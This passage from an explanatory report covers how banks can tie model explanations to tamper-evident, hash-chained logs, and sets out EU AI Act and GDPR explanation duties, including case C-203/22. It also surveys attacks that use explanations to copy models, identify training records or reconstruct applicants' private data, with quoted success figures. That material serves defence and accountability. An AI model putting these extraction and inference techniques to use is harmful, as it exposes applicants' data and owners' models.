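The company could then ask the reviewer to read explanations for only those 30 versions. At the same rates, the reviewer would flag 9 of the 10 altered versions and 1 of the 20 sound ones, so nine in ten flags would be correct. The company could investigate the 10 flagged versions first, but it shouldn't clear the other 20 based on the review alone, since one of them is altered.

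## Explanations and logs as evidence for accountability

A bank may not learn that its model made a harmful decision until an applicant complains months later. By then the bank may have replaced the model twice and edited the prompt several times. The fourth premise of the case for dashboards is that the bank's records let it hold someone to account. An investigator has to establish which version of the model ran, what it received and returned, and why it returned that output, and an explanation can help only with the last of these.

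### Which model does the explanation describe?

Suppose an applicant, Reyes, scored 0.60 in March, below the 0.65 the bank requires, and asks in November for the reasons. An investigator runs SHAP on the model now in service, the approved two-feature model from the earlier example. As before, SHAP assigns 0.30 to income and nothing to debt. But when Reyes was scored in March, an intruder had replaced the approved model with altered version A, which also gives her 0.60 but adds only 0.10 for income and 0.20 for debt.

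The investigator's calculation is correct, but it describes a different model from the one that made the decision. A hash of the running model, recorded in March, would reveal the mistake. Running the application again would not, because both versions return the same score.

The bank also has to record the input and output. Reyes may have corrected her income since March, and a language model that picks tokens at random can answer the same application differently on a second run. If the bank rents its model, the provider may have withdrawn the March version.

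If the bank has kept the March model, its settings and the application, it can calculate a new explanation at any time, perhaps with a better method, so the stored attribution is the easiest part of the record to replace. The bank should still keep it, because it shows what the loan officer saw. An officer who approved a loan when the dashboard listed a broker's name as the main reason bears more responsibility than one whose screen showed only income and debt.

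Identifying who altered the model requires other evidence, such as records of who signed in to the server and who approved each version.

### A log entry tied to the model

For each application, the bank's serving program could write an entry with these fields:

- the time
- the hash of the signed list of model files
- a hash of the settings, including the system prompt, the temperature and the software version
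- a hash of the application and a hash of the answer
- a hash of the explanation, with the method used and the hash of the model it explains
- the loan officer's identity and final decision
- the hash of the previous entry

The last field links the entries into a chain. If *eᵢ* is the rest of entry *i*, then

*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁).

If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, *h*₄₀₀ and the 600 values after it also change. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate all of them, so the bank should send the latest value to an outside party, such as its auditor, every evening. The intruder could still rewrite entries added since the last value was sent, but changing any earlier entry would contradict the auditor's copy.

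The entries contain hashes of the applications, answers and explanations, so the bank has to store the originals separately. It should add a random number to each original before hashing it, as in a commitment, so that nobody can use the log to confirm a guess such as "decline".

The chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the bank lodged the hash, but the entry could have been false from the start. A compromised program could run one model and record the hash of another. To rule this out, the bank needs an attested machine that measures the model and signs the entry, or a proof of inference for the answer. Without either, a bank that rents its model can check only the hashes of its own prompt and the reply.

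### A draft format for signed answers

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for records of this kind. A model's owner signs one statement about its training data, one about its weights, and one about each deployment. Each statement contains the hash of the one before. The deployment statement also names the key that will sign the model's answers. Each signed answer comes with hashes of the prompt, the output and the weights, as well as the time and a sequence number. A gap in the sequence numbers would suggest a missing record.

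The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has one author, from the company CyberSecAI, and is not an official standard. The March 2026 version was set to expire on 2 October 2026, and the IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

The signed record has no field for the model's settings or for an explanation. It includes a hash of the "input prompt", but the draft does not specify whether this hash covers a system prompt added by the provider. If the hash doesn't cover it, an edit like the one to Grok's prompt would leave the identifying fields unchanged. The draft also makes it optional to compare the recorded hash of the weights with a known good one, although this is the most important check for the bank.

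Old records could become hard to verify. Sharif recommends that providers keep publishing a retired signing key for 30 days and then move it to their own archives. A bank investigating Reyes's complaint in November would have to ask the provider for the key that signed the March answer, unless the bank had saved a copy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it. A bank that builds a loan system around an open-weight model could be both.

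| Article | Duty | Date for credit assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Deployers get enough information to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| 15 | The system is suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack | 2 December 2027 |
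| 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the amended Act |

Article 12 does not require the log entry described above. activeMind.legal's *Article 12* reproduces the provision's three purposes for logging, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and help deployers monitor its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A hash of the model would be an obvious way to detect a modification, but a provider could presumably argue that a version number is enough.

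Under Article 86, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a loan officer made the final decision based on the model's output. Because the duty falls on the deployer, a bank that rents its model has to give the explanation itself.

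These duties of explanation are separate from the cybersecurity duty in Article 15. A bank that fully protected the approved model but told Reyes nothing would still fail its duty to explain. It could also meet that duty and fail Article 15, by giving her an accurate account of a decision made by a model that an intruder had altered. A dashboard bought to satisfy Article 86 is therefore not evidence of compliance with Article 15.

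### The dates changed in 2026

Articles 12 to 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the new date is December 2027 for uses including credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

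It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. On that wording, the right has applied since August 2026, the date that Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave consumers before the amendment. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

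Under the amendment, if the bank puts its loan model into service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers the system only after a significant change to its design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A record of the model's hash and settings could therefore also matter in a dispute over whether the Act applies. A new hash would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was significant.

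### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), set out what such an explanation must contain.

According to the judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

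The Court held that CK could ask for an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that dashboards offer.

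The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one described to CK, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. When nobody can connect an explanation to the calculation behind a decision, a dispute can last for years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to get that ruling enforced. A signed record of the formula's version, her data and the score would have made it much easier to establish which assessment the phone company had used.

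The Austrian court feared that the right would be useless if companies could give false information that no one could check. Its expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The list might help her check the explanation but could contain other people's data.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. The Court rejected any such general exemption, including an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. A company that claims a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about third parties.

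A bank should therefore be ready to show a judge the model version and log entry behind a decision, even if the applicant receives only a one-paragraph explanation. The rules could still change. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note by the law firm White & Case, reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

### Standards for verifying models

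ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on AI security, requires developers who supply model components to others to publish cryptographic hashes so that recipients can check the components are authentic. It also requires operators to log system and user actions to help with investigations. Article 86 and the judgment do not specify how a bank should verify a model's files.

In 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published non-binding guidance titled *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It recommends using digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of a system's files, and storing hashes of each release in a protected place.

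### What explanations give away

Explanations can help outsiders copy a model or learn about the people in its data. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen studies copied models, nine identified records used in training, and four reconstructed private inputs or attributes. One study is counted in two of these groups.

The table gives results with and without explanations. A *gradient* shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input.

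| Aim | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a small classifier of handwritten digits at 95% accuracy | 1,000 queries | 10 queries that return gradients |
| Copy a picture classifier at about 81% accuracy | 20 million queries | 2.5 million queries that return gradients |
| Tell whether brain-wave records were in the training data | 58% accuracy | 77% accuracy with counterfactuals |

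Gradients are especially useful for copying a model because they can reveal its parameters. If a loan model is a weighted sum of an applicant's features, one gradient contains every weight. Counterfactuals show where the model switches from "decline" to "approve". In one study, a copy made with them agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. An applicant who receives one counterfactual learns very little about the model, but a public website that returns one for every made-up application is much easier to exploit.

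Oksuz and colleagues warn against ranking these results. Agreement of 93% between two models and an AUROC of 0.93 for identifying training records measure different things. Many studies also introduced a better attack along with the explanations, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. To isolate their effect, a researcher has to hold everything else fixed:

added leakage = success with outputs and explanations − success with outputs alone.

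One of the cleaner comparisons was between copies of image classifiers trained with explanations and copies trained without them. The explanations raised accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points, depending on the images.

The effect also varies within a single study. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance between a record and its counterfactual to guess whether the record was in the training data. On a set of home-loan applications, one version of this method identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Several other versions did little better than chance.

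An explanation can also reveal the application it describes, even if that application was never in the training data. Suppose each $1,000 of income adds 0.004 to a score and the average income is $50,000. If the model is a weighted sum and the software fills in missing features from average applicants, the Shapley value for income is

*φ* = 0.004 × (income in thousands − 50).

A reader who knows these numbers and sees an attribution of 0.08 can work out that the applicant earns $70,000. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact recovery is possible for linear models with exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues approximately reconstructed private inputs from explanations produced by commercial services. Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race or sex. In some cases the model had never received these attributes, but they could still be inferred because other features were correlated with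 them.

A stored explanation needs at least as much protection as the application itself. The risk grows when someone attaches a full attribution chart to an email or a complaint file.

### Giving each reader only what they need

Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that works against every kind of leak. Training a model with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can influence it, protects the training data but not a new applicant's data, which someone could infer from her explanation. A competitor can also still copy the model.

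Other defences alter the explanation. In one study, removing detail and adding noise reduced the leakage of training records by 46.5% to 95% and lowered usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. In another, a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point. Protecting only the model's confidence scores did little to stop attacks that used explanations. Those attacks still had an AUROC of 0.872 to 0.885.

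Query limits slow the copying of a model, but they are less useful when an attacker needs only a few hundred queries or can spread them over many accounts.

The bank could also vary the amount of detail by reader. Reyes would get a short account of the main reasons and perhaps one counterfactual. A loan officer would see explanations only for the applications they handle. An auditor would get the exact attributions, the log and supervised access to the model. Disputed trade secrets would go to the authority or court, as C-203/22 requires. This arrangement wouldn't stop an outsider who works out explanations from the model's decisions alone, and Oksuz and colleagues classify access control as a proposal not yet tested against these attacks.

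Applicants who can request the same explanation more than once can also reduce the added noise by averaging the copies. If the bank adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to each attribution every time, averaging 16 copies reduces the noise to 0.04/√16 = 0.01. The bank can prevent this by storing the first noisy version with the log entry and returning it every time, while keeping the exact values for the auditor.
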